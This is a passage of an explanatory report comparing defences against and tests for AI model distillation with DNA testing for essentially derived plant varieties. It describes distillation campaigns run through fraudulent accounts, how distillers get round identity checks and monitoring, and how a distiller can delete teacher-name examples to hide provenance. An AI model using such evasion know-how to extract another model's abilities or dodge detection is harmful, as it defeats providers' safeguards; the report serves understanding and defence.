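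Their alternative, CALA, does most of this work in advance by training a small add-on that adjusts the teacher's token scores. One training objective makes the text harder to learn from, and another keeps it close to the teacher's normal output. The provider needs the proxy only during this training and can afterwards set the add-on's strength from zero to full. Generating text with CALA took 22 percent longer than ordinary generation and used almost no extra memory.

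CALA also protected the teacher slightly better than antidistillation sampling did. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, students scored 47.7 percent after training on CALA's traces and 50.8 percent after training on those from antidistillation sampling, while the teacher scored 79 to 80 percent with either method. But in an audit of 50 traces from each method, only 36 of CALA's and 31 of the other method's contained strictly valid reasoning. A person learning algebra from the flawed solutions would be misled too. A simple countermeasure by the distiller also weakened CALA's protection, raising the student's score from 34.2 to 44.6 percent at CALA's strongest setting.

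*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tests another approach, rewriting the trace after the model has finished it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats several of these methods as versions of one problem, in which the provider chooses the permitted change that most harms the student. The methods differ in which changes they permit and which students they are designed to work against.

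The most serious doubt about these defences is whether they do lasting damage to the student model. Javaheri and colleagues found that mildly changing outputs or summarising reasoning lost almost all its protective effect once the student was trained further. They tested only mathematics, on students with at most three billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models or other subjects. But a serious competitor would normally keep training its model, so a test that stops straight after distillation probably overstates the protection.

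Stronger changes last longer, but they make the product worse. Javaheri and colleagues think providers would probably reject even a 10 percent relative fall in the teacher's performance. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that a distiller would train on, and a provider that removed them would lose the mathematician to a competitor. Farmers, by contrast, bought hybrid maize because it was better than what they had.

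### Identity checks and monitoring

Providers can also try to keep distillers from getting a model's answers. When Anthropic sees signs that an account is reselling access or operating from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened the checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Determined customers get round such checks with false identities and intermediaries, and new accounts soon replace banned ones. Honest customers lose some privacy and time, and some may not have the right documents. Anthropic hasn't published how many legitimate users fail the checks.

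Developers can monitor for patterns across requests. A request for a careful analysis of some data looks ordinary until tens of thousands of variations on it arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it has trained classifiers to recognise such traffic and built tools to find accounts that act together. It also shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies.

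Even an accurate classifier can flag many honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag 90 distillers' accounts and 999 honest customers' accounts. A provider that banned every flagged account would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, so it needs further evidence, such as payment details shared between accounts, before it acts. Anthropic hasn't published its classifiers' error rates.

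Finding patterns over weeks also requires keeping customers' data for weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. The company says this is to guard against hacking and biological weapons, but the same records would also help it find distillers.

Javaheri and colleagues judge that this kind of monitoring probably detects most campaigns only in hindsight. But Anthropic caught one by MiniMax while it was under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

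Refusing requests on whole subjects may work better than trying to identify the customer. Fable 5 blocks many requests about hacking, and Z.AI gave up trying to distil hacking ability from it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But the model also refuses honest security researchers, and Z.AI's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Blocking distillation may also make stealing the weights more attractive, as Anthropic acknowledges in its August report.

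### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic published its first detailed account on 23 February 2026. It attributed the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which mostly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using tools. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers and named seven Chinese companies.

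| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
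| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total given |

The increase partly reflects what Anthropic could detect, and the figures cover different periods. Not every exchange is a training example, either. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

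Other American companies have reported similar activity in less detail. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Hamamoto (2026) notes in *Anthropic Names Seven Chinese Labs for "Illicit Distillation"* that Moonshot denied distillation in July and that China's foreign ministry called the American agencies' September accusations a smear.

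### What account records can prove

Account records are good evidence of access. Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic has published its conclusions without the underlying records.

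The records can also be evidence of intent. A company has little ordinary reason to send millions of repetitive requests through disguised accounts, or to switch to a new model the day it appears. But some of the traffic is ambiguous. For example, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which could be used to train a model or just to test one.

But the records cover only activity on the provider's own servers, so they can't show that a particular model was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but its report offers no evidence of this. The case against MiniMax is somewhat stronger because the timing of its requests matched its public product plans, though that still doesn't show what the model was trained on.

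How much a model gains from distillation depends on which answers the developer keeps and what its model can already do, not only on the number of exchanges. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges disclosed in February would have a negligible effect on the company's next model and were probably the work of a small team. That may be right, but 150,000 is not a negligible number. Anthropic counts roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they produce a real improvement, and s1.1-32B was trained on only 1,000 examples.

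Unlike Pioneer in the Holden case, an AI provider may know exactly who collected its model's answers but still need evidence from the student model. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to provide this evidence, so that the teacher's answers leave a detectable mark in the student instead of weakening it.

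## Testing plants for derivation with DNA markers

A plant breeder who suspects that a rival's variety is essentially derived from their own may have only the plants to examine, whereas an AI provider has account records. The usual test compares the two varieties' DNA at a fixed set of positions and gives their genetic similarity as a number from 0 to 1. If that number reaches the threshold for the crop, the rival generally has to show how it bred the variety.

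### From a leaf to a similarity score

The laboratory first needs DNA that represents the whole variety. One plant is normally enough for a potato or a rose, because growers multiply these from tubers or cuttings. Plants grown from seed can differ slightly, so technicians mix the DNA of several. *Single nucleotide polymorphisms facilitate distinctness-uniformity-stability testing of soybean cultivars* (Achard, Butruille and colleagues, 2020) compared single soybean plants with mixtures of 5 to 17, using five varieties known to be less uniform than most, and found that 10 to 15 plants were enough. The seed industry's studies of oilseed rape mixed DNA from 40 plants.

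The laboratory then reads the DNA at a set of markers, which are positions where varieties of the crop often differ. Two types are common:

- An SSR (simple sequence repeat) is a stretch where a short piece of DNA, such as CA, repeats many times in a row. One variety may have 12 repeats and another 15, so a machine can tell them apart by copying the stretch and measuring its length.
- An SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism) is a position where varieties differ by a single letter of DNA, such as an A in one and a G in another.

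SSRs have more variants than SNPs. In the doctoral thesis *Identification of essentially derived varieties in maize (Zea mays L.)*, Heckenberger (2004) found between 3 and 26 variants at each of 100 SSRs. An SNP nearly always has only two, so unrelated plants often match at it by chance. But a chip can read thousands of SNPs at once, and the results are easier to reproduce than SSR lengths, which laboratories sometimes measure differently. Some Chinese standards use a third type of marker, the MNP, a short stretch of DNA containing several SNPs that the laboratory reads together.

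A poor choice of markers can bias the result. If a laboratory picked only SNPs that distinguish two maize lines, its panel would exaggerate the differences between those lines' descendants. The International Seed Federation's *Identification of SNP markers to aid assessment of essential derivation in maize* (2014) describes how seed companies avoided this. They dropped SNPs biased towards differences between the founder lines B73 and Mo17, then chose 3,072 spread evenly along the chromosomes. Plants inherit DNA in long blocks, so a panel with gaps could miss a whole block. The federation also publishes its panels so that any breeder can run the test, although this shows rivals which positions to change.

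Finally, the laboratory calculates the similarity. China's official formula for SSRs appears in FAS China's *China Launches Essentially Derived Varieties System with First Set of Ten Crops* (2026), a report from US agriculture officials in Beijing:

GS = 2*N<sub>ij</sub>* / (*N<sub>i</sub>* + *N<sub>j</sub>*)

*N<sub>i</sub>* and *N<sub>j</sub>* are the numbers of variants in the two varieties, and *N<sub>ij</sub>* is the number they share. A plant can carry one or two variants at each marker, depending on whether it inherited the same one from both parents. Suppose a test on five SSRs gives these fragment lengths:

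| Marker | Initial variety | Accused variety | Shared variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| 2 | 204, 208 | 204 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 97, 101 | 1 |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 1 |
| 5 | 122, 126 | 122, 126 | 2 |
| Total variants | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The similarity is (2 × 6) / (7 + 7), or about 85.7 percent. Under China's rules, this score would meet the 85 percent threshold for peaches but not the 90 percent threshold for peanuts. A real test would use many more markers.

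Statisticians call this measure the Dice coefficient, and other measures give different scores for the same plants. The Jaccard coefficient divides the shared variants by all the variants in either plant, which gives 6/8, or 0.75. Rogers' distance compares the plants one marker at a time and takes the average. In the example, the distance is 0 at three markers and 0.5 at the other two, so the average is 0.2 and the similarity is 0.80. Heckenberger prefers Rogers' distance because it gives every marker equal weight, whereas the Dice and Jaccard coefficients give more weight to markers where a plant carries two variants. A similarity threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the formula and marker panel are specified.

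### Why crops need different thresholds

Suppose a breeder crosses a protected wheat with another wheat that matches it at a share *s* of the markers, then self-pollinates the offspring until a line breeds true. That line will match the protected wheat at every marker where the parents matched, and at the other markers only where it inherited the protected wheat's variant. If *p* is the share of the line's genome that came from the protected wheat, the expected similarity between the two is *s* + *p*(1 − *s*). *EDV in Corn* (Bohn, Frisch and colleagues, 2007) uses this equation for maize.

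After *t* backcrosses without selection, the other parent's average share is 1/2<sup>*t*+1</sup>, as in Holden's maize pedigree, so the expected similarity to the protected wheat is:

1 − (1 − *s*) / 2<sup>*t*+1</sup>

| Backcrosses (*t*) | Parents share no markers (*s* = 0) | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary cross) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

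If the parents share 60 percent of their markers, a threshold of 0.90 is well above the average for an ordinary cross. If they share 80 percent, about half the lines from an ordinary cross would reach it, even though the breeder's exemption protects ordinary crossing. A crop whose varieties are all closely related therefore needs a higher threshold than a diverse one.

Heckenberger notes that unrelated varieties of barley and tomato are much more alike than unrelated maize lines. Similarity also varies within maize. European breeders keep separate pools of flint maize, which has hard, rounded kernels, and dent maize, whose kernels have a dimple. The average similarity between unrelated lines was 0.42 in the flint pool and 0.39 in the dent pool. It was only 0.26 between the unrelated European and American lines that breeders had crossed. Heckenberger recommends a separate threshold for each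 pool, because a single threshold would be stricter for breeders who cross within a pool than for those who cross between pools.

A laboratory can be more precise if it has both parents. Suppose an accused line's similarity to the initial variety is 0.85. If the initial variety's similarity to the other parent is 0.4, the accused line got (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 75 percent, of its genome from the initial variety, as expected after one backcross. If the parents' similarity is 0.7 instead, the same calculation gives 50 percent, as expected from an ordinary cross. Bohn and colleagues suggest simulating many offspring of the two parents and checking whether the accused line is more similar to the initial variety than an ordinary cross would explain. But the accuser often can't get the other parent, or doesn't know what it was. The laboratory then has to use the average similarity between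 unrelated lines, which may be far from the actual similarity between the parents.

Lines bred from a hybrid are less likely to cross a threshold, because they differ so much from the hybrid. Euroseeds (2024), which represents European seed companies, concludes that such lines are not predominantly derived from the hybrid.

### The seed industry's thresholds

The International Seed Federation has agreed on thresholds for several crops. *EDV* (Bruins, 2010), a presentation of the federation's work, describes two ways to set one. Researchers can measure pairs of varieties whose pedigrees they know and see how similar the derived ones are. Or they can measure every pair in a large sample and set the threshold so that only the most similar few percent of pairs exceed it.

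The second method, called the upper-tail or tail method, doesn't require pedigrees. However, it picks out the most similar pairs in any sample, even one in which nobody has derived a variety from another, so someone still has to find out why those pairs are so similar.

The lettuce study illustrates the problem. The researchers compared more than 80 varieties of three types using AFLPs, an older method that cuts up DNA and compares the pattern of fragments. In 2004 the federation set the threshold at a Jaccard similarity of 0.96 for all three types. In one type, 20 of the 595 possible pairs among 35 varieties scored above the threshold. The most similar pair, at 0.9985, came from selections within the same fourth-generation family. Two other pairs, at 0.985 and 0.974, each came from a single third-generation family. All three pairs may simply be close siblings.

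| Crop | Year agreed | Threshold | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 2004 | 0.96 | Jaccard, AFLPs |
| Oilseed rape | 2007 | 0.85 | Dice |
| Maize | 2008 | 0.82 and 0.90 | Rogers, SSRs |
| Perennial ryegrass | 2009 | 0.60 | Jaccard, SSRs |
| Maize | 2014 | 0.91 and 0.95 | Rogers, 3,072 SNPs |

The lettuce and ryegrass thresholds are closer together on the Dice scale, where lettuce's 0.96 becomes about 0.98 and ryegrass's 0.60 becomes 0.75. Ryegrass still has the lowest threshold. Its plants pollinate one another, so each variety is a population of genetically different plants, and even closely related varieties may have quite different mixtures of variants.

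Under the federation's 2002 code of conduct for ryegrass, which used AFLPs from 60 plants of each variety, a dispute went to arbitration if the squared distance between two varieties was below 7. Members raised concerns in 2004, and the federation started again with SSRs. For oilseed rape, it carried out four studies between 2001 and 2006 before agreeing on a threshold of 0.85. The studies showed that mixtures of 40 plants gave highly repeatable results and clearly separated all the varieties.

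Cotton varieties proved too alike for a marker threshold, so the federation uses ancestry instead. It treats a variety as possibly derived if the evidence suggests two or more backcrosses, or if more than 87.5 percent of its ancestry comes from the initial variety, which is the share expected after two backcrosses. The tomato figure is for a different problem, a rival using a company's parent line to make a hybrid. A Dice similarity as high as 0.78 between the hybrid and the line is grounds for suspecting this.

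Maize has two thresholds for genetic similarity. At the lower one, the accused breeder has to explain the similarity, and reaching the upper one is a strong indication of predominant derivation. Both had to change when laboratories moved from SSR to SNP markers. Researchers from the American and French seed associations tested 58 representative lines and 34 pairs of close relatives with both kinds of marker. The International Seed Federation's *ISF Guidelines for Handling Disputes on Essential Derivation of Maize Lines* (2014) explains that the same pairs looked more alike on SNPs, so the lower threshold rose from 82 to 91 percent and the upper one from 90 to 95 percent. This kept the rule as strict as before. Anyone who had applied the old 82 percent threshold to SNP results would have accused many breeders of independent lines.

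### Newer work on soybean and wheat

Soybean doesn't yet have an agreed threshold for derivation. In *Soybean EDV Threshold Development*, Nelson (2025) proposes estimating how similar a variety should be to the original variety after one or two backcrosses, as the industry did for maize. Too few public soybean varieties have two backcrosses in their pedigrees to measure this directly. Nelson's group has therefore identified more than 800 varieties from simple crosses of two parents, and is calculating what backcrossing would have produced.

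Nelson uses the soybean A3127 as an example. It came from a cross between Essex and Williams, which are 56 percent alike. Nelson adds half of the remaining 44 points to get 78 percent, then half of the remaining 22 to get 89 percent, and labels these the similarities after one and two backcrosses. But 78 percent is the expected similarity for a line from the ordinary cross, and 89 percent is for a line from one backcross. Two backcrosses would give 94.5 percent. If the industry set the threshold at 89 percent believing it represented two backcrosses, it would catch about half the lines that had only one. The work is at an early stage, and breeders still have to check the figures against their own varieties.

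*Exploration of Identification Techniques based SNP markers for Essentially Derived Varieties* (Pang, 2025) proposes a threshold of 92 percent similarity on SNP markers for Chinese wheat varieties. Pang's laboratory had earlier compared varieties on 146 SSR markers. Pairs that were at most 90 percent alike were distinct. Of the pairs above 90 percent, about 35 percent were not distinct, and the rest differed in only one or two characteristics. The laboratory then tested varieties with both kinds of marker and found that 90 percent on SSRs corresponded to 92 percent on SNPs. The threshold is therefore based on how different the plants looked rather than on how breeders had developed them.

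Pang also worked out how many SNP markers a laboratory would need. If two wheats are really 91.5 percent alike, a small sample of markers could easily put them above 92 percent by chance. Getting the right answer in all 100 simulations took at least 19,550 markers, so Pang recommends at least 20,000.

The threshold did less well on real wheat varieties. Pang tested 13 thought to be derived from known originals, and nine scored above 92 percent. The other four scored 90.7, 88.2, 82.6 and 72.3 percent. The one at 88.2 percent came from selecting an unusual plant within the original variety, which is one of the treaty's examples of how breeders derive a variety. The other three came from backcrossing. Pang reports no comparable test on independent varieties, so the false positive rate is unknown.

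In a separate group of 12 lines from a third backcross, similarity to the repeated parent ranged from 60 to 91 percent, so none reached the threshold. The formula predicts an average of at least 94 percent after three backcrosses, but it assumes no selection. A breeder who selects for characteristics from the other parent will keep more of that parent's genome. Even without backcrossing, a few of the true-breeding lines that Pang's group made directly from an ordinary cross were more than 92 percent similar to one parent.

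### China's thresholds

China published its first official thresholds in July 2026, for ten crops. Maize and soybean are not yet among them.

| Threshold | Crops and markers |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | Rice (MNPs), wheat (MNPs or SSRs), cotton (SSRs), foxtail millet (MNPs), peanut (SSRs), pepper (MNPs) |
| 88 percent | Rice (SSRs) |
| 85 percent | Oilseed rape (SSRs), Chinese cabbage (MNPs), faba bean (SSRs), peach (SSRs) |

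The summary in FAS China's report lists soybean where the official table and AgNavigator's *A landmark achievement* (2026) list Chinese cabbage.

The agriculture ministry says it based the thresholds on scientific algorithms, conditions in the industry and international practice, and that it will adjust them as breeding methods change. It sets a separate threshold for each type of marker, so a rice variety that was 89 percent similar to a protected one on both SSRs and MNPs would exceed the SSR threshold but not the MNP one. The two sides can agree on which markers to use, and if they can't, the authority deciding the case chooses. When tests lead to different conclusions, the authority also considers breeding methods, breeding records and family relationships.

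The seed federation found too little genetic diversity in cotton for a marker threshold, but China set one at 90 percent on SSRs. If many Chinese cottons are already 80 percent alike, ordinary crosses will often produce varieties above the threshold. The ministry's table gives no error rates, so breeders can't tell from it how often this would happen.

The ministry also requires DNA-testing laboratories to have national seed-testing accreditation, satisfactory results in comparisons with other laboratories during the past five years, and at least five experienced testing staff. Neither a laboratory nor its employees may breed plants, because breeders might have an interest in the result.

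### How often the test is wrong

The best evidence on errors comes from maize. Heckenberger tested 220 lines from universities and commercial breeders in Germany and the United States. The lines included 163 sets of a line and its two parents. Heckenberger knew how breeders had developed the lines and could therefore check how well DNA similarity distinguished ordinary crosses from backcrosses.

The two groups overlapped considerably. Lines from ordinary crosses inherited between 25 and 74 percent of their genome from the first parent, and lines from one backcross inherited between 51 and 80 percent from the repeated parent, so a line with 65 percent could have come from either. The backcrossed lines averaged 66 percent, well below the expected 75. Heckenberger thinks this is probably because breeders chose the most vigorous plants, which tend to keep more of the other parent's genome.

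Bohn and colleagues calculated error rates from the maize data, counting a line from an ordinary cross as independent and a line from one backcross as derived:

| Maize pool | Similarity threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint | 0.75 | 18% | 92% |
| Flint | 0.80 | 3% | 72% |
| Dent | 0.75 | 7% | 68% |
| Dent | 0.80 | 1% | 39% |

At a threshold of 0.80, which breeders' representatives had proposed, the test would rarely misclassify an independent line as derived, but it would miss more than a quarter of the derived flint lines and most of the derived dent lines. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would detect many more derived lines but misclassify nearly one in five independent flint lines. Heckenberger also adjusted the threshold for each pool to give a false positive rate of 5 percent. The test then detected 77 percent of derived flint lines, 63 percent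 of derived dent lines and only 15 percent of derived lines bred from European and American parents.

These rates depend on treating one backcross as derivation, which the treaty doesn't require. Under UPOV's guidance, a court could well decide that 75 percent of the genome is not enough, and many of the lines counted as detections would then be false positives. Telling one backcross from two was even harder within the flint and dent pools, where the test detected a smaller share of the lines with two backcrosses, with the false positive rate again at 5 percent.

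More markers would solve only part of the problem. With 100 SSRs, a flint threshold of 0.79 had a margin of error from about 0.71 to 0.87, so Heckenberger considered 100 the minimum and recommended testing a second set in doubtful cases. The 3,072 SNPs now used for maize are much more precise. In the seed federation's comparison with a panel of nearly 27,000 SNPs, results from the 3,072 SNPs had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.031 for 163 SSRs.

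Even a perfect measurement would leave some overlap between ordinary crosses and backcrosses, because plants inherit chromosomes in long blocks and some get much more from one parent than others do. *Identification of essentially derived varieties with molecular markers* (Heckenberger, Bohn and colleagues, 2005) used computer simulations to show that adding markers reduces the overlap only down to a limit set by the plant's genetics. The overlap is smaller in species with more or longer chromosomes, because the parents' DNA has more chances to mix, which brings each line closer to the average. This is another reason a threshold that works for one crop may not work for another.

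### Laboratory mistakes and mixed seed

Modern SNP tests are highly repeatable. When Achard and colleagues compared soybean results from five laboratories, more than 98.88 percent of the readings agreed. Two samples of the same soybean might therefore test as 99 percent alike instead of 100, which would matter only for a variety very close to the threshold.

Random mistakes tend to make close relatives look less alike, because a misread marker usually turns a match into a mismatch. Differences between plants of one variety have the same effect, so both favour the accused breeder. Heckenberger recommends repeating the laboratory work and adjusting thresholds to allow for the bias.

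Differences between stocks of the same variety can be much larger than laboratory errors. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Parameters for Defining "Essentially Derived Varieties" of Maize Inbred Lines*, tested 28 seed samples of 21 well-known Chinese maize lines. An inbred line should have identical copies of every gene, and on average only about 1 percent of the markers in these samples showed two variants. But different stored samples of the same line differed at between 0.13 and 13.16 percent of the markers. The two samples that differed most were only about 87 percent alike, below the 91 percent threshold for derivation. A laboratory that compared an exact copy with the wrong seed sample could therefore conclude that the copy was independent.

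Yan and colleagues recommend checking the purity of the seed before testing for derivation. It would also help to test several samples of the initial variety to see how much they differ from one another. If they differ by 6 percent, a 6 percent difference between the initial variety and the accused variety is weak evidence that a breeder changed anything.

### Identifying a variety and proving derivation

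DNA markers are very good at identifying varieties. UPOV's *Determining a threshold for genetic conformity in potato seedlings* (2014), by a Scottish government scientist, puts the chance of two different potato varieties matching on nine SSR markers at about 1 in 2.8 million, though it is higher for close relatives. Each extra marker makes a coincidental match less likely. The main exceptions are mutants. King Edward potatoes and the red-skinned Red King Edward gave identical results, because a mutation can change skin colour without affecting any of the markers.

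Proving derivation is harder, because siblings can also be very alike. The potato study tested about 1,000 seedlings from five crosses. Each cross between two varieties produced 9 to 28 pairs of seedlings that were at least 85 percent alike. Self-pollination produced far more such pairs, 193 for the variety Fontane and 473 for Ramos. Among nearly 400,000 pairs of commercial potato varieties, only six were that similar, excluding mutants and suspected labelling mistakes. A threshold based on commercial varieties would therefore have wrongly flagged hundreds of sibling pairs.

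Convergent breeding can also take a variety above a similarity threshold, so *A strategy to establish Genetic Similarity (GS) thresholds* (Nelson, 2026) says that anyone assessing derivation must consider the pedigree as well.

Similarity doesn't show which variety came first, either, because if A is 96 percent similar to B, then B is also 96 percent similar to A. This is a particular problem with mutants, where DNA can show almost conclusively that one variety came from the other without showing which was the original. The breeder needs dated evidence, such as registration records, old seed samples or sales invoices.

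A DNA score is also a poor guide to how different two plants look. Achard and colleagues studied 322 soybean varieties using 5,346 SNPs. Among pairs whose DNA was more than 90 percent alike, 38 percent still differed in form, including some that were up to 98.6 percent alike. The team proposed a cautious threshold of 96 percent, below which examiners could presume that two soybeans are distinct. A variety below that threshold could still be essentially derived. A high score also doesn't show whether the accused variety kept the original's essential characteristics, the point that decided the British mandarin case.

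Markers are more reliable for checking a pedigree that the accused breeder has supplied. If the breeder names two parents, the laboratory can test both and look for DNA that neither could have contributed. A few mismatches may be mutations or laboratory errors, but hundreds mean the pedigree is wrong. Breeding records described JiV057 as a mutant of a maize line called 444, but Yan and colleagues found that about 15 percent of its genome had come from another plant. A similar check on the gypsophila Blancanieves helped Danziger win its case in Tel Aviv.

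## Testing models for distillation

Tests for distillation examine the text a suspect model generates, or the probabilities it assigns to text that a possible teacher generated. A tester can't compare two models the way a laboratory compares two plants' DNA, because a student inherits none of its teacher's weights.

The tester's access determines which tests are possible. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate the probability it assigns to any passage, but a company that sells access online may return only text. Only the teacher's owner can see the reasoning it hides from customers or mark the teacher's outputs in advance.

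### When a chatbot gives another model's name

When asked which model it is, a new chatbot sometimes gives the name of a competitor's model. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot gives its own name, and a model trained on web pages can learn to produce the same sentences. The name can also come from a dataset that someone else made with the competitor's model. Rawat and colleagues warn that today's leading models probably build on one another through complex chains of this kind.

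A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled. A distiller can search its training set for the teacher's name, delete those examples and add a few that give the correct name. A useful test must rely on evidence that is harder to remove, and it must distinguish the teacher's influence from habits that many models share.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues compare the suspect with a reference model, ideally the version its developer had before the suspected distillation. The test has four steps:

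1. The tester collects about 200 questions, which need not be the ones the distiller used.
2. Each candidate teacher answers them.
3. The tester calculates how well the suspect and the reference model each predict every answer.
4. The candidate whose answers became most predictable between the reference model and the suspect is the likeliest teacher.

The measure of prediction is the loss, the average of −log *p* over the tokens in an answer, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A lower loss means better prediction. The score for each answer is:

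score = loss under the reference model − loss under the suspect

Suppose teacher A's answers have an average loss of 1.3 under the reference model and 0.9 under the suspect, while teacher B's have losses of 0.8 and 0.7. Subtracting the suspect's loss from the reference model's gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.1, so the test picks A. The suspect predicts B's answers better than A's, but so does the reference model, probably because B's text is simple and predictable.

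The team tested 19 small students that it had distilled from three teachers, with four candidate teachers for each student. The test identified the right teacher for all 19, but for only two when the team skipped the subtraction and used the suspect's loss alone. The test also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven real models known to be its students, including s1.1-32B, although the team did not know all the details of how their developers had trained them.

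The tester needs token probabilities from both the suspect and the reference model. The test is therefore practical for models from a company such as Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many successive models, but not for models from a company that sells only text output. Some developers also have no earlier model that would make a suitable reference. To test OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, the team had to use GPT-2 XL, a far older model with a different design, and called the result highly uncertain. The test can fail even with a closely related reference. For a student of GPT-OSS-120B built on an instruction-tuned Llama model, it worked with an instruction-tuned reference but not with a version without that training.

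The test also depends on the teacher's reasoning traces. When the team scored only R1's final answers, the test didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven real students. Outsiders therefore can't rely on the test when a provider returns only summaries of the reasoning. The provider has the full traces, but a distiller who received only summaries would have trained on those, so the provider should probably test with the same kind of text it sent to customers.

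Unusual instructions to the teacher can also hide its style. The team distilled four students from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using a specialised prompt that changed how the teacher wrote, and the test identified the teacher for only two of them. When the team showed each candidate a few of the student's own answers, so that it would write in a similar style, the test identified the teacher for three.

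### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

The right teacher was always among the candidates in those trials, but it might not be in a real dispute, and one candidate would still come first. The tester therefore has to decide whether that candidate's lead is large enough to be evidence that it was the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues measured this lead as the difference between the two highest average scores. They tested each of the 19 students on two sets of mathematics questions, with and without its real teacher among the candidates, which gave 76 decisions. The best single threshold, a lead of 0.067, gave the right answer in 85.5 percent of them. The same threshold was right in only 53.6 percent of 28 similar decisions about the seven real students, little better than chance.

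The team then checked which kind of unfamiliar case reduced accuracy. When the team set the threshold without the students built on one base model, accuracy on those students was 82.9 percent. When it left out the students of one teacher instead, accuracy on them fell to 60.5 percent.

The team's final verdict requires the same teacher to win on both sets of questions, each time with a statistically significant lead over the threshold. Under this rule, the test detected 13 of the 19 students. With the real teacher removed, it made no false detections for unfamiliar students but 5 out of 19 for unfamiliar teachers.

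Some teachers leave a much stronger signal than others. The test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models, but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which doesn't write reasoning traces. A threshold suited to one teacher can therefore be wrong for another, much as a similarity threshold for one pool of maize can be wrong for a pool whose members are more closely related. The experiment had only three teachers, so it is tentative evidence that the signal's strength depends on the teacher.

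Setting the threshold for the right teacher raised accuracy to 92.9 percent. The team set it using six of R1's seven real students, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each student. The test detected six of the seven students and made no false detections when R1 was removed from the candidates. It missed s1.1-32B because R1's lead was too small on one of the two sets of questions, although R1 came first on both.

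These false detections also show only how often the test identifies the wrong teacher for a distilled model. All 19 students had a teacher, and the team created its negative cases by removing that teacher from the pool. The results therefore don't show how often the test would flag a model trained without distillation.

Rawat and colleagues found a separate clue for one teacher, OpenAI's o1, which uses characters outside the basic ASCII set more often than other models. They wrote each of o1's answers in two ways, once with the original characters and once with plain codes in their place. A student of o1 should predict the original version better, after adjusting for the reference model. The adjusted gap between the two versions was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students the team had distilled from o1. It was at most 0.037 for models with no known link to o1, and close to zero for most of them.

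DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 0.937, far larger than any of these. This result adds to the same team's evidence that R1 may have learned from o1. But the reference was an older and much smaller DeepSeek model, so other changes in training could have contributed to the gap. The result also comes from only 100 questions in one set, and the team doesn't treat it as sufficient proof.

### Comparing the text alone

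*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim et al., 2026) proposes SCOUT, a test that compares sentence structure and needs no probabilities or earlier version of the suspect model. A program replaces each word with its part of speech, so "we add both numbers" becomes pronoun, verb, determiner, noun. It then counts every run of three, four or five tags and averages the counts over each candidate model's answers to profile that model's writing. The program discards the 15 percent of patterns whose rates vary least between candidates, because they do little to distinguish one candidate from another.

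A suspect's answers may be close to a candidate's profile just because that candidate writes in a common style. SCOUT corrects for this using the other candidates:

*Z* = (suspect's average distance from the profile − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

If the suspect's distance from teacher A's profile is 0.30, the other candidates average 0.42 and the spread is 0.06, *Z* is −2. If its distance from B's profile is 0.25 and the others average 0.27 with the same spread, *Z* is about −0.33. The suspect is closer to B, but its closeness to A is much more unusual, so A is the better candidate. SCOUT names no teacher if the two lowest scores are too close.

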